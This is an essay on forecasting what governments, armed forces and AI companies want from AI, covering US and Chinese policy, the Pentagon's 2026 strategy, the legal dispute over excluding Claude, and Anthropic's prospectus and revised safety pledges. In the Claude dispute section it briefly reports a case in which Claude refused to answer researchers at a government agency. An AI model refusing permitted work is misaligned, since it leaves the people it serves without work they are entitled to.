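An end state is a condition that someone could tell had been reached, such as a working research platform or a twentyfold increase in computing power. A relative aim, such as leadership or dominance, concerns only the gap between one country and another.

| Document | Aim | Kind of aim |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan (2025) | Global dominance in AI | Relative |
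| Genesis Mission (2025) | A shared AI platform for research | End state for the platform, none for science |
| OMB memo M-26-04 (2025) | Truthful and neutral models in federal contracts | End state, but with no agreed measure |
| US cybersecurity order (2026) | Safer government systems and "global AI dominance" | Partly relative |
| White House accord (2026) | Controls, audits and board oversight at six companies | End state, with dates |
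| China's AI Plus (2025) | 70 per cent by 2027, 90 by 2030, an "intelligent society" by 2035 | End state, vague by 2035 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Limits on harmful and high-risk uses | Limits, with no destination |
| UK action plan (2025) | Twenty times the public computing power by 2030 | End state for computing power |

Suppose the United States wants its best models to stay a year ahead of China's. In 2035, it can meet that aim with systems little better than today's if Chinese progress stalls, but it will need far more capable ones if China's laboratories automate most of their own research. Knowing the aim doesn't help a forecaster tell which outcome is more likely. If China also wants to lead, both governments will spend heavily and watch each other closely, and neither has a level of capability at which it would stop.

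A government that aims to stay ahead can still cooperate with its rival, because two countries that slow down equally keep the gap between them. Days before Trump spoke of a winner and a loser, his government had agreed with Beijing to hold regular talks on AI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. The talks and the chip controls are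 both consistent with an aim to stay ahead, but abandoning either would be consistent with it too.

### A back-test from 2023 to 2026

Older documents, whose outcomes are known, show how reliable this kind of reading is. At the end of 2023 the main US document in force was President Biden's executive order of 30 October, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It built on President Trump's order of December 2020, which had started the inventories. A forecaster could have read both on 31 December 2023 and written down what they implied for 2026.

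| Implication for 2026 | Position in December 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must report very large training runs to the government | Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the 2026 framework is voluntary | Wrong |
| The government assesses leading models for hacking ability | The June 2026 order requires a classified test | Right |
| Agencies have chief AI officers | OMB still requires them | Right |
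| Agencies list their AI uses every year | The latest list has 3,611 entries | Right |
| Government uses that affect rights or safety need extra safeguards | OMB requires them for "high-impact" uses | Right |
| Officials use AI to find flaws in government software | The June 2026 order expands this work | Right |
| Equity guides federal AI policy | Purchasing rules target ideological bias instead | Wrong |
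| Washington helps to build an international framework for AI risks | Washington rejects global governance of AI | Wrong |
| Washington discusses AI safety with its competitors | US and Chinese officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the two governments agreed on a new dialogue in September 2026 | Right |

The first row concerns models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which was more than any known model had used in 2023. The evidence on chief AI officers and safeguards comes from an April 2025 OMB memo, which AGORA summarises in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The rejection of global governance comes from a speech in India in February 2026, which the administration reported in *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (White House, 2026).

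Six of the nine implications came true. If the forecaster had given each of the nine a 90 per cent chance because a presidential order supported it, she would have expected about one miss, not three. All three misses concern matters the two parties dispute: duties on private companies, the meaning of fairness, and international rules, while most of the hits concern the routine management of government.

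She could have predicted much of this pattern by asking which measures had already survived a change of party. Trump's first administration started the inventories and Biden kept them. OMB still cites the 2020 order in memo M-26-04. Even the chief AI officers took over duties that the 2020 order had given to other officials. The reporting rule for large training runs, by contrast, was only two months old. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls OMB's memos "intermediate instruments" that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. The back-test suggests that forecasters should pay more attention to these memos than to the presidential orders they implement.

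The score depends on who writes the list. Splitting the first row into separate duties to report on training, the security of the finished model and computing clusters would make the score six out of eleven. The second row would be wrong if it specified that companies must hand over their own test results, as Biden's order required. No list drawn from the 2023 documents would have included the accord, so a good score on the implications is weak evidence of how many surprises to expect.

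### How the documents mislead

Offices within the US government disagree about what they want from AI. The June 2026 order followed months of reported argument between officials worried about cyberattacks and others who wanted to avoid burdening developers, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May after technology executives objected, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The draft had given the government 90 days with a new model, and the final order gave it 30, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. A forecaster who treated the draft as the government's settled aim in early May would have predicted a period three times too long.

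A different error is to read too much into broad aims. Biden's order had eight guiding principles, including safety, innovation, support for workers, privacy and American leadership, and almost any later policy would have served at least one of them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance that a ministry will automate half its benefit decisions by 2030, and the ministry then publishes a strategy for "efficient and trustworthy AI". If 95 per cent of ministries that go on to automate publish such a strategy, and so do 90 per cent of those that don't, her estimate should rise only to 31 per cent. Suppose instead that the ministry signs a contract for a system that can issue decisions, a step taken by 60 per cent of ministries that go on to automate and 10 per cent of those that don't. Her estimate should then rise from 30 to 72 per cent.

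Knowing why an office bought a system may not be enough to forecast its use, because another office may find a different use for it. In the late 2010s San Diego fitted thousands of street lamps with sensors and cameras to save electricity and count cars and pedestrians. In 2018 police began to use the video in criminal investigations, and in 2023 the city council approved a network of streetlight cameras for the police. Someone who had read the original purchase papers would have forecast better traffic data, but to forecast the police use she would have had to ask who else might want the video and whether any rule barred them from using it.

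Anyone who relies on the public lists of government AI will overestimate how clerical it is, because the uses kept secret are more likely to concern policing and security than paperwork. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department withheld some information from its 2025 inventory, and Brookings notes that the federal lists leave out AI deployed through DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. The NSA's test for dangerous models is classified. In September a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for reviewing those models, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

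### The case that administrative aims are stable

Some would say this makes the task look harder than it is, because governments have long wanted cheaper administration, faster decisions and closer control of their own operations. Presidents describe these aims differently, but officials still have forms to process. The United States counted its 1890 census with punched-card machines for much the same reasons that agencies now buy chatbots and software that summarises documents.

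The US record supports this view quite well. Biden's order told agencies to remove bureaucratic obstacles and discouraged them from banning generative AI outright. When the White House (2025) announced new rules for federal AI under Trump, an official blamed slow adoption on unnecessary bureaucracy and promised efficient spending. Most of the aims that survived the back-test were of this kind. For the next few years, more use of AI in routine paperwork is probably a safer forecast than anything about licensing or treaties.

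For a century, every government has wanted both to limit costs and to keep control of its decisions. These aims conflict, and their stability doesn't help a forecaster predict which will prevail. If a benefits ministry handles a million claims a year and an official has to spend 15 minutes reading each file before the software's decision goes out, the ministry needs 250,000 hours of work a year, or about 150 full-time staff. If the software decides alone, the ministry needs almost none of them. A staffing forecast therefore depends on which arrangement the ministry chooses.

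## Finding out what armed forces want from AI

Like the benefits ministry, an army must choose between software that advises a person and software that acts alone. But it publishes much less about how it chooses, and its rivals read what it does publish. The United States is again the best place to start, because a strategy, an audit, a set of contracts and a court case became public there within ten months of 2026.

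### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, set out its AI strategy in a memo dated 9 January. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He wants staff to redesign their work as if today's AI had existed when they first planned it, rather than just add AI to existing routines. He divides the effort into three areas and starts seven projects.

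| Area | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Combat units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Faster and better simulations |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons in hours, not years |
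| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence changes from fixed postures to "dynamic pressure" |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Three million staff get access to commercial AI models |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | AI agents take on office work |

Some of this is easy to turn into forecast questions. The intended users of each project had to demonstrate it for the first time within six months. The department's AI office had to arrange for new commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Officials had 180 days to add a term to every AI contract allowing the department to put the product to "any lawful use".

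All of these targets concern capability or deployment. Hegseth asks for measures of how fast AI arrives, how much people use it and what it does for their missions, and he ties future funding to such measures. He names no effect, such as fewer casualties or cheaper logistics, for judging whether the strategy worked.

Usage logs become less reliable when managers reward use. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who refuses to see any product that his staff have not run through AI at least once. Each run will count as adoption in the logs, whether or not it improved anything. Another official told her that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with a commercial model, what took four hours on government systems. He complained that he couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil, although the department had trained sailors in Hawaii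 to build agents that July. A forecaster should give usage logs less weight than usual when managers have made use a target.

Hegseth is much less specific about limits. He tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. His memo doesn't list any decisions that must be left to a person, though the department may still have such a list, since a classified annex covers further projects.

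He gives no end state either. He expects a race "for the foreseeable future" and wants to stay ahead in it. A forecaster can infer from this faster buying and more experiments over the next two years or so, but hardly anything about how much autonomy weapons will have in 2035.

### Rules, staff and money

Two older documents do set limits. In 2021 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, signed a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, which call for oversight, testing and monitoring, among other things. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the tenets are not binding in the way a department instruction is. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons has more force. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate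 levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. But it bans no class of weapon and does not define what level is appropriate, so the department could delegate much more to machines without changing the directive.

Czyz directed GAO's October 2026 review of how far the department follows the tenets. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about ten projects selected from the Pentagon's more than 300, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Most of the officials reported taking at least first steps towards following the tenets. Six had identified risks in using their projects in the field, four said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment.

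The six projects with identified risks may well be the better-run ones, because a team has to look for risks to find any. The four with unaligned requirements are more worrying, although some of the ten were at an early stage. GAO did not choose the projects at random, so nobody can extrapolate from these counts to the other 290 or more. Even if it had, finding unaligned requirements in four out of ten would be compatible with a rate of anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent across all projects.

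Staffing is a better guide to the department's priorities. The division responsible for the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A working council on responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. That lapse began under President Biden, whose officials had written the plan, so Hegseth's preference for speed can't explain all of the neglect. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that independently tests weapons cut from 126 civilian posts to 30, though staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

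The department's budget suggests that it mainly wants drones, rather than the chatbots and agents its strategy emphasises. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, the first time it had given them their own budget line. Only $200 million of that, about 1.5 per cent, was specifically for AI and automation, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. The line also covers uncrewed aircraft, ships and ground vehicles, and their software. Some of that software is also AI, so the 1.5 per cent understates AI's share.

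The Pentagon is also spending heavily to make its data usable. In July 2026 it awarded Accenture $821 million for work on one data platform, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The contracts the Pentagon had signed with four leading AI companies a year earlier were worth at most $800 million altogether.

The armed services may not all want the same thing. GAO warned in February 2026 that the army, navy and air force may be funding research that doesn't match the priorities of the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon’s Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026). A forecast based only on his priorities could therefore miss what each service later buys.

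### Contracts, Maven and a new command

Those four contracts, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, date from July 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that more than 400 pages of the paperwork became public after The Intercept sued for it. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from combat and intelligence to logistics. The contracts also provide for the companies and the military to share information with each other, and the companies' engineers help work out what the military will use the models for. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the military settles its aims before it meets its suppliers. The government also blacked out much of the text, so she can't read all the limits the contracts set.

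Evidence of use in war is stronger still. American newspapers reported in March 2026 that US forces were using the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran. Maven is Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps commanders choose and manage targets, and it then ran on Anthropic's model, Claude. If the reports are right, commanders trusted a language model enough to keep it in a major campaign. Although the accounts came largely from unnamed officials, they are good evidence that the model was deployed. They are poor evidence of its effect, because they could not show what the campaign would have been like without it.

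Reorganising the armed forces is harder than writing a strategy, so a new command is stronger evidence of an aim than a new strategy is. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's staff plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Creating such a command requires an act of Congress. If Congress does not act, the planners intend the defence secretary to delegate powers he already has.

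Suppose a forecaster gives Congress a 40 per cent chance of authorising the command in time. If it does, she thinks the department has an 80 per cent chance of meeting its date. If it does not, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the department would declare success using delegated powers. Her overall chance is 62 per cent (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5). But almost half of that comes from the case in which the headquarters has no legal basis of its own and may control little money and few units. Because the Pentagon would be judging whether it had met its own deadline, she should add a question about what the command controls, such as whether it has its own budget line in the fiscal 2029 request.

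### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put models on the government's classified networks. It loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans conflicted with Hegseth's order that every contract allow "any lawful use".

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new wording, and Amodei refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's account that cites the court's opinion. The next day President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk". On 6 March the department's chief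 information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

Hegseth had used two laws, and they led to opposite results in court. One law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that a company openly enforcing its contract terms did not fit that definition, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. She permanently blocked the designation under that law and the wider campaign against the company, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

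The other law, from 2018, covers the danger that "any person" may manipulate a product. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under this law. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent. The government's evidence included a case where Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

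Meanwhile, part of the same department was using the company's most powerful model. In April, The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* cited an Axios report, based on two sources, that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had access to Claude Mythos Preview. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA* cited a later Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Anthropic later announced that the government had lifted a set of restrictions on Mythos 5 and another model, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

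By 10 September about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, Michael told reporters, and Maven had moved months earlier. After the appeals court's ruling, a spokesperson said that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The statement did not mention the NSA. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former security officials supported Anthropic a week after it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, in a filing that cited the Pentagon's continuing interest in Mythos. On 18 November the government asked the court to refuse the rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

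OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump announced the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, which sounds much like Anthropic's two bans. But OpenAI's published wording on weapons applied where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control, and the 2023 directive leaves the department a lot of room to decide when that is. OpenAI also published limits for national security work in July 2026. Such limits bind the military only as far as the contract repeats them, so a forecaster should look for the contract before relying on the company's list.

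### Who decides the use

A forecaster in January 2026 might ask whether Claude will still be running on the Pentagon's classified networks at the end of the year. Claude is already in use and popular, so by extending the trend she might put the chance at 97 per cent. If she considers the supplier, the buyer and the courts separately, she might give a 25 per cent chance that Anthropic refuses the new terms, a 60 per cent chance that the Pentagon then orders Claude removed, and a 70 per cent chance that the courts let the order stand. Multiplying these gives a 10.5 per cent chance of removal, so she still expects Claude to stay.

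She would have been wrong too, but she would have known what news to watch for. She would have raised her estimate of the chance of removal to 42 per cent when Amodei refused, and to 70 per cent after the removal order. Even 70 was probably too low, because Judge Lin's ruling in Anthropic's favour still let the Pentagon drop the product. The courts had much more influence over how far the ban spread to other agencies and to contractors' unrelated business than over whether the military had to keep a supplier it no longer wanted.

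A forecast of what the military would use AI for would have been more accurate than a forecast of which company would supply it. Someone who predicted in January that Maven would still run on a commercial language model in December would have been right, since the Pentagon replaced Claude with rival models. The supplier's refusal forced the military to spend months migrating and may have left it with somewhat lower quality, but it did not stop the military from using a language model in Maven. It might have if every capable supplier had refused, or if one model had been far better than the rest. The NSA's continued use of Mythos suggests that one model could realistically have such a lead.

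### Reading China from outside

China's leaders publish broad aims for their armed forces, with target dates, but the country has no public audit office like GAO to question its officers, and newspapers can't sue the army to obtain its contracts. The armed forces are to meet a set of goals by their centenary in 2027, largely complete their modernisation by 2035 and become "world-class" by the middle of the century. China's 2019 defence white paper describes a shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI is used throughout command, intelligence and weapons. In 2022 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of uncrewed, intelligent combat capabilities.

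Purchase notices provide more detail. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University searched more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. From these and other figures they estimated that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the American military. But they had to guess how much spending was missing from the public records. If an analyst assumes that public notices cover half of all spending when they cover a fifth, her estimate will be too low by a factor of 2.5. The notices also can't show whether the equipment worked or is still in use.

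Analysts also read Chinese military journals, where officers discuss drone swarms and machine-aided command. These articles are proposals rather than policy, and foreign readers tend to translate the boldest ones. The Pentagon publishes a yearly assessment of China's military that draws on secret intelligence, but the Pentagon's budget depends partly on how serious the threat looks.

China's stated limits on military AI need to be read as carefully as its ambitions. At the United Nations in 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that no one can stop once they start and that learn on their own beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the proposal would have restricted very little. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use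 nuclear weapons. That commitment is clearer, though it leaves out conventional weapons and neither side can check that the other is keeping it.

An outsider can be fairly confident that China wants AI throughout its armed forces by 2035. It is much harder to judge how much of it will work by then and which decisions Chinese commanders will leave to machines. Forecasters should use a wider range for both than they would for the United States.

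### Guessing at the rival

What the US government wants from military AI depends partly on what it expects the Chinese government to do, and vice versa. Suppose country A and country B must each decide whether to require a person to approve every attack or let weapons act alone. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for A and then for B.

| | B keeps human approval | B lets weapons act alone |
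|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A lets weapons act alone** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries like mutual restraint best. If A is 75 per cent sure that B will keep human approval, restraint is worth 3 to A on average (0.75 × 4), and letting weapons act alone is worth 2.75 (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2), so A chooses restraint. If A's confidence falls to 60 per cent, the values become 2.4 and 2.6, and A lets its weapons act alone. A switches when its confidence drops below two-thirds. Its preferences have not changed, but an observer would see it abandon a limit it had seemed to value.

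A misreading can be enough to cause this. A Chinese analyst will find no mention of human control in Hegseth's memo and may give the 2023 directive too little weight. An American analyst may take a colonel's article for a decision by Xi. If both governments' confidence falls below two-thirds, both give up human approval and each gets 2 instead of 4.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If a country gets 5 instead of 3 for letting its weapons act alone against a restrained rival, it does better by letting them act alone whatever the rival chooses, and reassurance is useless. Hegseth's claim that "speed wins" implies something like this. If the weapons are unreliable and hit the wrong targets, letting them act alone may be worth less than restraint whatever the rival chooses, and a government will keep human approval without any treaty. So a forecaster has to judge how much advantage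 speed gives and how reliable the weapons are before she can say whether talks between the rivals would change their aims.

### Old aims and new wars

Armies have always wanted to act faster than the enemy, reach further and deter attack, and many analysts think that AI serves these aims without changing them. Maven's history supports this view. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video faster than people could. Google withdrew in 2018 after its staff protested, Palantir took over much of the work, and Claude was brought in and later removed, but through three administrations the military still wanted to make sense of more information in less time. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been in the autonomy directive since 2012. Officials also kept working on the responsible-AI plan after the people who wrote it left office, and had finished 35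 of its 64 tasks by April 2026.

Others argue that war and new capabilities change what armies want. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, few Western armies planned to lose thousands of cheap drones. The approved mission of the Autonomous Warfare Command now includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. A new model can also change aims. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic out, but one of its agencies evidently considered having Anthropic's Mythos model more important.

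Both views fit the evidence at different levels of detail. Armies' broad aims are stable enough to forecast which functions they will keep paying for over the next ten years, including surveillance, logistics and faster command. Those aims are of little help in forecasting whether an army will buy ten drones or ten thousand, or how much risk it will accept, which determines whether a person approves each attack. In the United States, the largest recent change in accepted risk came before the war with Iran. Between the 2021 memo and the January 2026 strategy, the Pentagon went from asking staff to build in oversight to telling them that delay was the greater danger, and the main event in between was an election. A forecast that extends past January 2029, when the next president takes office, should give the chance of another such reversal at least as much weight as the chance of a new war.

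## Finding out where companies and their users are taking AI

The Pentagon was able to drop Claude because rival companies had models to offer, and the AI that governments and armies use in 2035 will probably come from a few such companies. These developers leave more evidence of their aims than armies do. They report revenue, sign contracts with dates and prices, and keep logs of how millions of customers use their products.

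### Missions and money

The table compares what five developers say they want with who pays them and who controls them. The percentages are shares of revenue in 2024. Zhipu is a Beijing company that releases many of its models for anyone to download.

| Developer | Stated aim | Main source of revenue | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Subscriptions to ChatGPT, then sales to businesses | A non-profit foundation appoints the directors |
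| Anthropic | Advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Businesses that pay by use | A trust elects four of seven directors, and the founders control most other votes |
| Google | To organise the world's information | Advertising (76 per cent) | Two founders hold about half the votes |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Advertising (98 per cent) | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
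| Zhipu | AGI | Installing models on customers' own computers (about 85 per cent) | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, with state-backed funds among its investors |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Zhipu have customers who want different things from them, though the companies' missions are similar. OpenAI needs a product that hundreds of millions of people open every day, while Anthropic earns most when a business gives its models long jobs that use a lot of computing power. Zhipu has to make models that a Chinese bank or ministry can run on its own premises. Google and Meta can give an assistant away if it keeps people looking at adverts.

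OpenAI has restructured twice while its mission has barely changed. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and in 2019 added a profit-making subsidiary that capped investors' returns. In October 2025 it removed the caps and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a public purpose against the owners' financial interests. The non-profit foundation kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the board, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent. Forecasters who read the financing terms had reason to expect the 2025 restructuring, because SoftBank could have cut its promised investment by $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

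Anthropic's stated purpose has been just as steady. Willison (2026) found that the company's 2021 incorporation papers promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions changed this to humanity's "long term benefit". The company's 2026 filings use almost the same wording. Meanwhile, revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Because the stated purpose fits a company of either size, it can't help anyone forecast how large the company will become.

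### Anthropic's prospectus

American securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is stronger evidence than a speech. But liability also gives lawyers a reason to list every harm they can think of. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing covers risks, including some to humanity's existence. The length of the list doesn't show which of these risks the managers take seriously. The filing also doesn't let anyone hold the company to its mission. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the term "Company Purpose" 42 times but tells investors it can't assure them that it will achieve that purpose.

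Anthropic's financial figures are more useful. Its customers mostly pay according to how much they use its models, and it expects these payments to remain the source of most of its revenue. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the first half of that year, 48 per cent of sales went through the marketplaces of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, which also sell Anthropic computing power and build competing models.

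Anthropic's commitments to suppliers are the best evidence of what it intends. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It owes $69.8 billion of that within twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, it would take in $67.8 billion over a year, slightly less than those payments alone.

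If the company spread the whole $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would spend about $90 billion a year. Computing cost it 55 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. To keep that proportion, it would need revenue of about $163 billion a year, 2.4 times the third-quarter rate. Anthropic evidently plans to sell much more machine work by 2030. It has some room to fall short, since it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, and either side can end a $120.5 billion deal with SpaceXAI at 90 days' notice. But most of its contracts for computing capacity are binding however little it uses, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

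Ordinary shareholders will have little say in this. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the public, can sue over the company's duty to balance profit and public benefit, and in a listed company they need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, from Boston 25 News, reports that experts told the Associated Press the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

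This structure protects Anthropic from investors who want faster profits, but not from its suppliers. If the board wanted to halt sales for a year on safety grounds, it could ignore shareholders, but the company would still owe money to Google and Amazon.

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei argues the conflict is smaller than it looks, because businesses want models they can control and understand. If he is right, good sales are consistent with either motive, and only cases where the two conflict can show which one drives the company. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was one such case, although the contract was worth at most $200 million, under 5 per cent of a year's revenue at the 2025 level. The wider federal ban was the larger threat. The company also says it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The delay probably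 cost it more, but outsiders can't tell how much.

### Two pledges that changed

In June 2018, days after deciding to leave the Pentagon's Maven project, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people, and surveillance that breaks international norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, in line with user goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

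Anthropic made its pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, which set thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model would need on reaching each one. This system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped this requirement. The company now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company promises to stay in line with them only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

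Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It added in the new policy that the world could end up less safe if it paused while less careful developers continued. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *Time* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

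A forecaster who counts only pledges that have changed will overestimate how often pledges end. Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months, and Anthropic's lasted two years and five months. Two endings in about nine years imply a 22 per cent chance that a pledge will end in any given year, and a 37 per cent chance that one made today will survive four years. If a proper search also found eight similar pledges still in force after three years each, the yearly chance of ending would drop to 6 per cent and the four-year chance of survival would rise to 78 per cent.

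The circumstances of the two changes are more informative than their dates. Both companies could rewrite their own rules, and both blamed competition. Anthropic also noted that the situation it feared, pausing while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. So the pledge never required a pause in its 29 months, and Anthropic withdrew it when a pause began to look likely. Both companies had taken smaller steps earlier. Google took a share of a Pentagon cloud contract in December 2022, two years before it changed its principles. In May 2025 Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of its next security standard, eight days before that standard first applied to one of its models.

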